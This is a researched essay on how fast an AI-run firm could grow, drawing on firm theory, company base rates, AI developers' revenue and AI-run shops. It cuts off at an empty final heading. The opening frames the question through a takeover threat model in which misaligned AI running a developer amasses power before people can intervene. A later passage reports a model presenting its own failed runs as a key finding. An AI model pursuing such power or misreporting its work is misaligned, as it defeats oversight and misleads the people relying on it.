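# How fast a firm with fully automated cognitive labor could grow revenue and capital

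## What is a firm with fully automated cognitive labor?

A fully automated firm is a hypothetical company in which AI does all the cognitive labor, meaning any work that a person could do through a computer, such as designing, analyzing, programming, selling, and managing. People may still do the physical work, such as laying cable or driving trucks, and may still own the shares. The idea interests economists because an ordinary company puts so much effort into hiring and training people as it grows, and a firm whose workers are software could skip most of that.

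How fast such a firm could grow also matters to writers on AI takeover. Some of them argue that misaligned AI systems (those pursuing goals their developers did not intend) running an AI developer could turn the company's wealth into power. This depends partly on the company getting rich before anyone catches up with it or intervenes. The limits on its growth are how much customers will buy, how much money it can obtain, how quickly it can add physical inputs such as chips and factories, what rivals with similar AI do, and how soon its growth draws the attention of people who could stop it.

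### Three versions of the firm

The simplest such firm sells AI labor to other companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already has a business like this, though people still run it. Customers pay by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate AI agents. Such a firm's revenue is roughly the amount of AI work sold times its price, so it depends on how many chips the firm has and how much work customers can find for the AI.

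Another version of the firm uses its automated labor to make products and sells those, such as software, films, drug designs and engineering plans. It can collect the full price of a product rather than only a fee for labor. But it has to win customers in every market it enters, and it still relies on other companies' factories to make physical goods.

The most ambitious version also owns automated factories, robots, and power plants. Only this firm could build machines that build more machines, a process that some forecasters hypothesize could accelerate into an "industrial explosion." Slow construction would also limit this firm more than the others. A firm with idle chips can put another thousand AI workers on a job within hours, but a new chip plant takes years to build, so a growth estimate for a firm that sells AI labor is very weak evidence of how fast a firm that owns factories could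 grow.

### What a copy costs

An AI worker is a trained model running on chips. The developer pays to train the model once and can then run many copies of it, each with all the skills of the original from the start. Each copy needs compute, the chips and data centers on which AI runs, so the supply of compute determines how many AI workers can operate at once.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a rough estimate by the research group Epoch AI from October 2025, puts the number at about 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It combines two methods, both starting from a figure of about 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI's models. The first divides that figure by the roughly 240,000 tokens a person gets through when thinking at 380 words a minute for an eight-hour day, which gives 80 million workers. This treats a token of AI output as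 equal to a token of human thought, which may be generous. The second method uses the number of tokens AI needs to complete a task. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so the same output matches only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The interval is very wide, and the count covers only tasks that the AI of the time could do. Still, the central figure is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer (2.1 million people) and well under 1% of the world's workforce, so a firm with that much compute would be very large for a company but a small part of the economy.

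The copies are cheap but not free. Epoch AI estimated that an hour's worth of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a human engineer. Prices for the most capable models start higher and fall quickly. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June at $50 per million output tokens, down from $125 for the restricted model before it. Anthropic now charges $40 for Fable 5.2. At that price, an hour's worth of human work would cost $4 to $40 if Fable 5.2 needed as many tokens per task as GPT-5 did. A developer using its own model avoids the markup but loses the revenue it could have earned by using those chips to serve customers.

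### Patel's automated firm

The best-known description of such a firm is *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel assumes AI that can do basically anything a human can do. He argues that the larger change comes from AI workers being digital, which lets a company copy, merge, scale and evolve them, and that most people miss this because they imagine a very clever assistant. He calls the essay loose speculation and gives it only a 25% chance of being roughly right about how these firms will work.

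Because AI workers can be copied, Google could have a million software engineers, each with the judgment and unwritten know-how of its best ones. It could also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects copying to affect management even more. A human chief executive cannot oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of one AI executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, review every piece of code and conduct every negotiation, and none of them would have a career of its own to protect.

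Merging means that all copies can learn what any one of them learns. A central model would send out specialized copies and then absorb their experience through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct edits to the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). This is the most speculative part of the essay. Patel predicts almost no miscommunication inside the firm, but concedes in a footnote that having to compress thoughts into words may be useful, because it forces the sender to work out what matters.

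Patel uses "scaling" to mean that filling a role costs as much as the compute it uses, and rare talent is no longer scarce. The expensive roles are then those where more thinking keeps improving the results, and he suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on compute for its AI chief executive alone.

The idea of evolving firms comes from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen asks why the best-run company of fifty years ago has not cloned itself and taken over every industry. Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Companies vary and markets select among them, but companies cannot replicate because they consist of people. Even a spun-off division often turns out nothing like its parent. An automated firm could replicate because it consists of software and data.

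Copying has a drawback that Patel's essay mostly leaves out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors do not cancel out as they often would among many different people. In a firm with 30,000 identical managers, all of them would tend to miss the same problems.

### Would one firm absorb the economy?

Patel asks why a company that can create a skilled worker for any task at the cost of compute would ever pay another company's markup. He takes the first half of his answer from the economist Ronald Coase.

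In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why one big firm does not produce everything. Using a market is costly because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and write contracts. Giving orders inside a firm avoids much of that cost. But organizing also has costs, and they rise as the firm grows, because the person in charge has more to coordinate and makes more mistakes about where people and machines would be most useful. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm.

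Patel reasons that AI will lower internal costs so much that firms will become much larger than they are now. Hadfield and Koh reach a similar view from the research on organizations. To them, the obstacles to firm growth that economists have listed since Coase, such as slow communication and employees who shirk, seem to apply to humans and not to AI. They also describe a model in which cheaper coordination shifts an economy quite suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

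But AI also makes markets cheaper to use. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, observe that AI agents could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance at very low cost. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, which raises the cost of keeping many kinds of expertise in-house. Coase noted that the telephone makes a large company easier to run, but that firms will shrink if it cuts the cost of using markets by more. His theory can't predict whether AI will make firms larger or smaller until someone measures both effects, and nobody has been able to do that for firms with fully automated cognitive labor because none exist.

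Patel doubts that a single "gigafirm" would take over, for a reason he again takes from Branwen. Planning inside a company is fast, but it can lose touch with reality. Profit and loss give slow, crude feedback (a business that learned only whether it had gone bankrupt would get one bit of information about millions of decisions), but they are hard to fake. A company that absorbed its suppliers, rivals and customers would lose that check. Patel allows that the balance may shift toward bigger firms as AI improves. His argument is about how large a firm could eventually get and has little bearing on how fast it grows, since a firm could grow for years before bad internal planning hurt it.

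### The Penrose effect

The classic work on how fast firms can grow is *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) by the economist Edith Penrose. Economists of her day mostly treated a firm as a cost curve, but Penrose wanted to know what went on inside firms. *Edith Penrose* (Langlois, 2024) recounts that she spent the summer of 1954 watching managers make decisions at the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals maker. According to *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy* (Michie and Oughton, 2024), she asked whether something in the nature of any firm limits how fast it can grow.

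Penrose found that management limits how fast a firm can grow. Expansion takes planning, and only people who know the firm can plan for it. A company can hire clever outsiders, but they have no experience of the business or of each other, and the existing managers have to stop their own work to bring them in. Mahoney (2009), in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, writes that the managers a firm has today determine how many new ones it can absorb in the next period, and that once the newcomers have learned the work, everyone has time for another round of growth. A firm that hires faster than this becomes less efficient. Economists later named this the Penrose effect.

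Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a new manager takes half a year of an experienced manager's time, and that the firm can spare a fifth of its managers' time for training. A firm with 100 managers then has 20 manager-years available for training each year, enough to train 40 new managers. Its management can therefore grow by at most 40% a year, however much money the firm has.

AI removes most of this. A copy of an experienced AI manager already knows everything the original had learned, so it needs no introduction to the firm, and making the copy takes up nobody's working time. In the example, the 40% ceiling disappears, and the supply of compute limits the number of managers instead.

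When the firm enters a new business, however, there is no experienced manager to copy, and people outside the firm have some of the knowledge it needs. Langlois describes how Hercules developed a cellulose gum during the Second World War to replace a scarce lubricant. Hercules was sure the gum had other uses but didn't know what they were, so it advertised in the trade press, challenging potential customers to find some. Soon many kinds of companies were buying it. AI might have thought of many of those uses in an afternoon, but the customers would still have had to try the gum in their own products and decide to rely on it.

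Other delays have nothing to do with management. Concrete takes time to set and power plants take time to build. A hospital or a bank will want a track record before it hands over important work, and building one takes time. The firm also has to pay for chips and buildings before they earn anything. Some of these delays may have gone unnoticed in ordinary companies because those companies run short of managers first, which is Penrose's limit. Without that limit, these delays determine how fast the firm can grow.

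### Measuring growth

"Growth" can refer to several quantities, which can grow at different rates. Revenue is the money customers pay over some period. Young companies often quote run-rate revenue, which scales recent sales up to a full year, for instance by multiplying a month's sales by twelve. It measures the current pace of sales, not the money earned over a year. Profit is what remains after costs. A seller of AI labor with $100 billion in revenue and $95 billion in compute bills has $5 billion left to spend as it likes.

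Market value is the total price of a company's shares. It depends on what investors expect, so it can double in a month even if the company builds nothing. Investors use "capital" for the money they put into a business, but physical capital means the things used for production: factories, machines, power plants, data centers and robots. The distinction between revenue and physical capital matters for the takeover argument, because a firm whose high revenue goes straight to chip suppliers gains much less power than one that controls a large stock of machines.

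A convenient way to compare speeds is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If revenue goes from R₀ to R₁ over a period t, then

doubling time = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(R₁ ÷ R₀)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a firm whose annual revenue rises from $10 billion to $30 billion in twelve months. Its doubling time is 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.099, or about 7.6 months. Three years at that pace would take it from $10 billion to $270 billion, and six years to about $7.3 trillion, so a great deal depends on how long a company can keep such a pace up.

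## How fast have companies grown so far?

Every growth rate on record comes from a company with human workers, and most companies have grown slowly, especially once they were large. Anthropic and OpenAI are exceptions. They are also the closest existing comparison for a fully automated firm, because they sell AI labor.

### Base rates

*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) covers sales growth at the world's top 1,000 listed companies by market value from 1950 to 2015. Its figures are adjusted for inflation and include companies that have since disappeared. Over ten years, the median company increased its sales by 4.9% a year. Sales grew by more than 45% a year in 133 of 41,645 ten-year periods. At 45% a year, sales double in about 22 months.

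Growth slows sharply with size:

| Sales at the start (2015 dollars) | Median yearly growth over ten years | Share growing over 25% a year for ten years | Share growing over 45% in a single year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $325 million | 9.8% | 11.9% | 15.1% |
| $1.25–2 billion | 5.1% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 3.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| $12–25 billion | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Over $50 billion | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

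Even these figures slightly overstate how fast companies grow, because a ten-year record includes only companies that lasted ten years. About half of all public companies disappear within ten years of listing.

In February 2015 Elon Musk hoped to increase Tesla's sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion to roughly $346 billion. In data compiled by Mauboussin and colleagues, no company of Tesla's size had grown by even 35% a year for that long.

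*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) measured how many companies on the American stock exchanges beat the median growth rate several years in a row. It covered 1951 to 1998, with about 2,900 companies in an average year. If each year were a coin toss, 3.1% of companies would beat the median for five years in a row and 0.1% for ten. For sales, the actual shares were 6.3% and 0.9%, so fast sales growth persists somewhat, but rarely for long. For profits, the shares were 3.0% and 0.2%, about what chance would produce.

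Chan and colleagues point out that a company can raise sales by selling at a steep discount, but that competition tends to reduce unusually high profits. A firm that plans to grow by reinvesting its earnings could therefore increase its sales quickly for years without earning much to reinvest.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025 Epoch AI searched the past fifty years for US companies that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within a decade. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, it found seven. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, Google took ten, and the other four fell in between. Seven years means a doubling time of about 25 months, or growth of 39% a year, so even Tesla grew more slowly than Musk had hoped. Some companies reached $10 billion very fast and then stalled, including the vaccine maker Moderna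 and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, neither of which had passed $40 billion.

The forecasting company FutureSearch made a similar list with a lower starting point, $1 billion. Microsoft took 28 years to get from there to $100 billion, Amazon 18, Google 14 and Facebook 11. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took only six, a doubling time of about 11 months. The time needed to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion has fallen by roughly 40% per decade. Inflation accounts for some of that decline, and the list includes only companies that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many tried.

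Companies can grow even faster from a smaller base. Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, according to Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth*. That is a doubling about every nine months.

### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic has grown faster than any of these companies, and from a larger base than Google had. Its run-rate revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $5 billion seven months later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*. The figures below for the end of 2025 and early March 2026 come from Axios. Those for April and May come from the company's own announcements, quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog. The July figure comes from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic disclosed the latest figure before listing its shares, and it is reported in EconoTimes'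 *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | |
| End of July 2025 | $5 billion | 3.0 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 5.9 months |
| Early March 2026 | $19 billion | 1.9 months |
| April 6, 2026 | $30 billion | 1.7 months |
| Mid-May 2026 | $47 billion | 2.0 months |
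| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 5.4 months |
| October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 9.5 months |

The doubling times are approximate because some of the dates are uncertain. For example, Anthropic said only that it had passed $47 billion earlier in May, so the doubling time up to that point could be about one to three months. But whichever day in May is used, growth was slower afterward, and slower again after July. A doubling time of 9.5 months would still mean growth of about 140% a year. In the Base Rate Book, only 1.3% of companies with more than $50 billion in sales grew by at least 45% in a single year.

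Run-rate figures also depend on how a company calculates them. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year, so an unusually good or bad month changes the figure a lot.

Quarterly revenue is a firmer measure because it counts actual sales. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). Most of that rise came before the third quarter. Revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026), so it grew by about 140% from the first quarter to the second and by less than 50% from the second to the third. Costs also jumped in the third quarter, and Anthropic returned to an operating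 loss (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

Growth may not have slowed steadily. Quarterly sales of $17 billion amount to $68 billion a year, only slightly above the run rate at the end of July, so much of the rise to $81 billion must have come late. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) does describe a startling surge in a single month. It adds that Anthropic warned investors in the same filing that its growth may slow sharply.

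In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) mainly blames competition for the slowdown in growth. He writes that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, some had concerns about how its Fable model retained their data, and OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

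You and Bye, writing before the third-quarter results, suggest a different explanation, that growth comes in spurts. Anthropic's AI became good enough at programming in late 2025 to work as a coding agent, a program that carries out software tasks by itself, and many customers started paying for it at about the same time. Once most customers who want a new ability have bought it, growth slows until the next one arrives. OpenAI's revenue followed this pattern after it launched ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024.

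### OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's growth was slower but, until recently, much steadier. Its run rate was $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $13 billion in August 2025, according to Epoch AI. By August 2026 it had passed $40 billion, about twice the level at the end of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026). On average, the run rate doubled about every 7.4 months both before and after August 2025.

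The figures since then are less clear. OpenAI had indicated a run rate of about $70 billion for September, but in October it told investors that the true figure was $20 billion lower (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). An error that large is a good reason not to read too much into any single run-rate figure. OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year instead (Dina, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, 2026). At the end of November its run rate was still about $50 billion, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). It would have to grow by 40% in December to meet its year-end target.

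These figures fit Mowshowitz's explanation fairly well. OpenAI gained in late summer while Anthropic struggled, then stayed flat in October while Anthropic surged, as one would expect if customers were switching between them. But switching can't explain a slowdown in the two companies' combined revenue. You and Bye put the total at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, a doubling time of about four months. By the end of October it was around $131 billion, and the doubling time since August had lengthened to about nine months.

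The total is imprecise because the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys AI through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it is. The difference affects growth rates less, as long as each company keeps its method and makes about the same proportion of its sales through cloud providers over time.

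### How well did forecasters do?

For a long time, forecasters who expected Anthropic's growth to slow soon were wrong, including Anthropic itself. The Information reported in mid-2025 that the company's base case for that year was $2 billion in revenue and its optimistic case was $4 billion, but its run rate had already passed $4 billion by then. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic told investors in 2026 that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July. The run rate reached $65 billion.

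Epoch AI extrapolated from past trends instead. In 2025 it estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year and would exceed $20 billion by the end of the year, which was about right. It later fitted growth rates of tenfold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI, and projected that Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's around August 2026, at $43 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of February 2026 to April 2027. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, at about $30 billion.

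Epoch AI also found some evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year in mid-2025, which would have delayed the crossover to December 2026. Growth then rose to its fastest rate yet, so the slowdown of late 2026 may also be temporary.

Extrapolated from the end of 2025, Epoch AI's main trends imply revenue of about $61 billion for Anthropic and $55 billion for OpenAI by the end of October 2026. The actual figures were $81 billion and about $50 billion, so the trends came within about 15% of the combined revenue. The companies had expected slower growth in 2026, with OpenAI budgeting for about 2.2-fold and Anthropic for fourfold or less. OpenAI's budget was close, but Anthropic had already grown ninefold by October.

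A more famous forecast appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional leading AI developer reaches $100 billion in annual revenue by mid-2027 and uses its AI to speed up its own research. FutureSearch worked out where that revenue could come from. Its analysis depends on AI continuing to improve at its recent rate and becoming reliable at complex knowledge work.

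In its list of companies that grew from $1 billion to $100 billion, FutureSearch projected that OpenAI would do so in four years, from 2023 to 2027, if it stayed on its trajectory. Yet according to Gradient Flow's *OpenAI's $125B Claim*, FutureSearch called OpenAI's own slower projection of $125 billion by 2029 highly implausible in practice, because reaching it would require unprecedented exponential growth.

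The *AI 2027* figure now looks conservative, if anything. Anthropic would reach $100 billion by the end of June 2027 even if its doubling time lengthened to 26 months, about the pace of Tesla and Meta on their record runs. If it kept up its August-to-October pace, it would get there in early 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted in November 2025 at $100 billion by 2027 (Ma 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). OpenAI still has to double its revenue to get there.

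But a correct revenue forecast only weakly supports the rest of the scenario, because customers can spend $100 billion on coding agents and chatbots even if AI is not about to automate AI research.

Extrapolation also gets less reliable the further it goes. If the revenue of the leading AI developers kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, according to You and Bye. They call this extrapolation very naive and not a reasonable forecast. They argue that within six years either the growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

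### What carries over to an automated firm

Anthropic's growth shows that customers can take up AI labor very quickly. Its revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to about $47 billion in the first four and a half months of 2026, so buyers found the money, approved the purchases and put the AI to work at that pace. Before 2026, it was reasonable to argue that corporate buying habits alone would prevent such fast growth. A fully automated firm selling better AI should be able to grow at least as fast from a similar size, provided that it has enough compute and rivals don't undercut it.

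An automated firm would avoid the problem of hiring enough people, but it is less clear how much faster it would grow as a result. Anthropic still grows by hiring. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that Anthropic's workforce was tripling every year, while OpenAI's was growing 1.7-fold. If that continued, Anthropic would have 360,000 employees in 2030 and 9.4 million in 2033, which is more than any company has today.

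Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2025, three times as fast as its workforce. Penrose's limit, the time managers need to train new managers, was probably not the main constraint on its sales. If so, removing that limit would speed up sales less than one might expect, and most of the benefit of automation would have to come from better products or lower costs.

The older base rates, by contrast, may be too low for an automated firm. Penrose's management limit probably explains part of why large companies have grown so slowly, and an automated firm would escape that limit, but other causes would remain. Chan and colleagues found that the median company's profits grew at about the same rate as the economy, and they doubted that businesses as a whole could do much better for long. A company that already sells to most of its possible customers has to find new markets or take sales from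 competitors, even if its cognitive labor is automated. The base rates combine all these causes, so nobody can separate out the effect of management and calculate how fast an automated firm would grow.

There is also a selection effect, because people study Anthropic and OpenAI for their fast growth. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to developing AI models, including Mistral and the Chinese developers, had a revenue run rate below $1 billion as of late 2025 or 2026. Many of these companies also had capable models and money to spend. An automated firm chosen at random might resemble one of them, although writers on AI takeover usually have the leading developer in mind.

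Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That was more than half of its revenue for the quarter, so its sales are a poor guide to how fast a firm could build up physical capital.

Size may matter most. Both companies had annual revenue below $10 billion during most of the period for which figures exist, and neither has yet been a very large company for a full year. If Anthropic's sales in the last quarter of 2026 match its October pace, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion. Even after adjusting for inflation since 2015, that would put it in the top tenth of companies by sales in the Base Rate Book, those above $25 billion. About 1 in 300 companies of that size went on to grow by more than 45% a year for three years.

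## How well do AI systems run businesses now?

Anthropic and OpenAI have grown fast by selling AI labor, but people still run both companies. The most direct evidence on whether AI could run a company comes from a few very small shops, most of them set up by Andon Labs, an AI safety company. None has yet made money consistently without much human help.

### Project Vend

The first shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of it. Claudius had to make a profit and keep its balance above zero for a month, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic let its Claude AI model run a vending machine* (2025). It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack. Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling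 the model, acted as its wholesaler.

The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it was bad at recognizing a good deal. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

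Anthropic blamed most of these mistakes on poor tools and on training that makes its models too eager to help. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, look up suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the quotes were realistic.

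Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, but this helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. In one message it reported $2,649.20 in sales toward a $15,000 target and miscalculated the remaining gap by about $64. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence." Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and so had many of the same blind spots. Hadfield and Koh had warned of this problem with copies, and it would matter far more in Patel's automated firm.

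The return to profit is weaker evidence of better AI than it looks, because the models, tools and rules all changed during the same months, and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had not tired of this, talked the system into giving away its entire stock when Anthropic let them test it, and the machine went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Even in Anthropic's friendlier office, people had to step in when Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 American law forbids, and when Claudius offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

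Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business. A simulation is an inexpensive way to compare models over long stretches of work, but its customers do only what its designers thought of. Anthropic ran the real shop partly for that reason. Customers there wanted tungsten, which the designers of a simulation probably would not have anticipated.

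### A store and a café

Andon Labs expanded from an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 under an AI agent called Luna with a budget of $100,000 (podcast episode, *World's first AI store manager*). Luna handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios 2026, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*).

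Early visitors to the San Francisco store run by Luna, an AI, found no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Early on, the store had taken in only about $2,000. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna could do each task of running a shop but might lack something more strategic. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A visitor in September found the store without customers and losing money fast.

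Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month as the store, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini and started with a budget of $21,000. In its first month or so, the café sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of the budget, according to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Andon Labs hoped that the drop in the budget mostly reflected the cost of opening.

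Mona had managed the opening fairly well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Its daily ordering was much worse. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and on some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. In a post quoted in *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026), Andon Labs reports that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until they explained that the eggs would probably explode.

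By November, opening costs no longer explained much of the café's failure to make a profit. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. The café had taken in about $200 a day in the spring, so it has probably lost customers since the novelty wore off.

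The AI manager costs $120 a day, which is cheap by Stockholm standards, but the café has too few customers to pay for it. If each customer spends $12, it takes ten sales to bring in that much. A café with ten times as many customers would need more bread, but not ten times as many decisions about bread, so the AI's cost per sale should fall as a business grows.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

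Cafés are a poor test of AI's strengths because so much of the work is physical. Epoch AI tested models on office tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders scored each result against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November 2026 round, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

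Scores may be rising quickly. In an October round of six models and 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in less than a month, while OpenAI's did not change. Epoch AI also dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that work.

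A model that scores 82% on a task may have automated less than 82% of it. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements and missing the hard ones. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so an employer who trusted the report would have been worse off than one with no report.

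In the November research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That may be the most serious fault for a fully automated firm, which would rely on AI to judge AI. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from 3D design, where a reviewer has to open the project file and inspect the geometry to catch a faked 3D model. An AI that can't reliably use the software for design work can't use it for this check either.

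### Very small companies

Companies in which one or a few people leave most of the work to AI are another source of evidence. Their admirers often cite revenue per employee, which can reach millions of dollars, but such examples are very weak evidence because people hear mainly about the companies that succeed.

Suppose 10,000 people each start a one-person AI company. Ten of the companies reach $5 million a year in revenue, and the rest make $2,000 each. An article about the ten would truthfully report revenue of $5 million per employee, but the average across all 10,000 is about $7,000. To avoid this selection bias, a researcher would have to list the companies when they start and keep counting the ones that close.

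Revenue per employee also leaves out work done outside the firm. A founder with $5 million in sales may spend $4.5 million of it on contractors, advertising and AI services. A fully automated firm would have hardly any employees, so its revenue per employee could be enormous even if it were losing money. Profit after compute costs would be a better measure of how well the business is doing.

Broader samples show much weaker results. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist studied 493 large companies, excluding the seven biggest technology firms, and found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had stayed flat. These companies were not chosen for their success with AI, so they are a useful check on success stories. But they are established organizations with many human workers, and a company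 built around AI from the start might do better.

In November 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month (Mollick 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 cities and counties to write the first issues, and it estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before launch, partly because he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them something good in return. He suspects that it could have worked with a few hours of human help a week.

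### Would better AI fix the failures?

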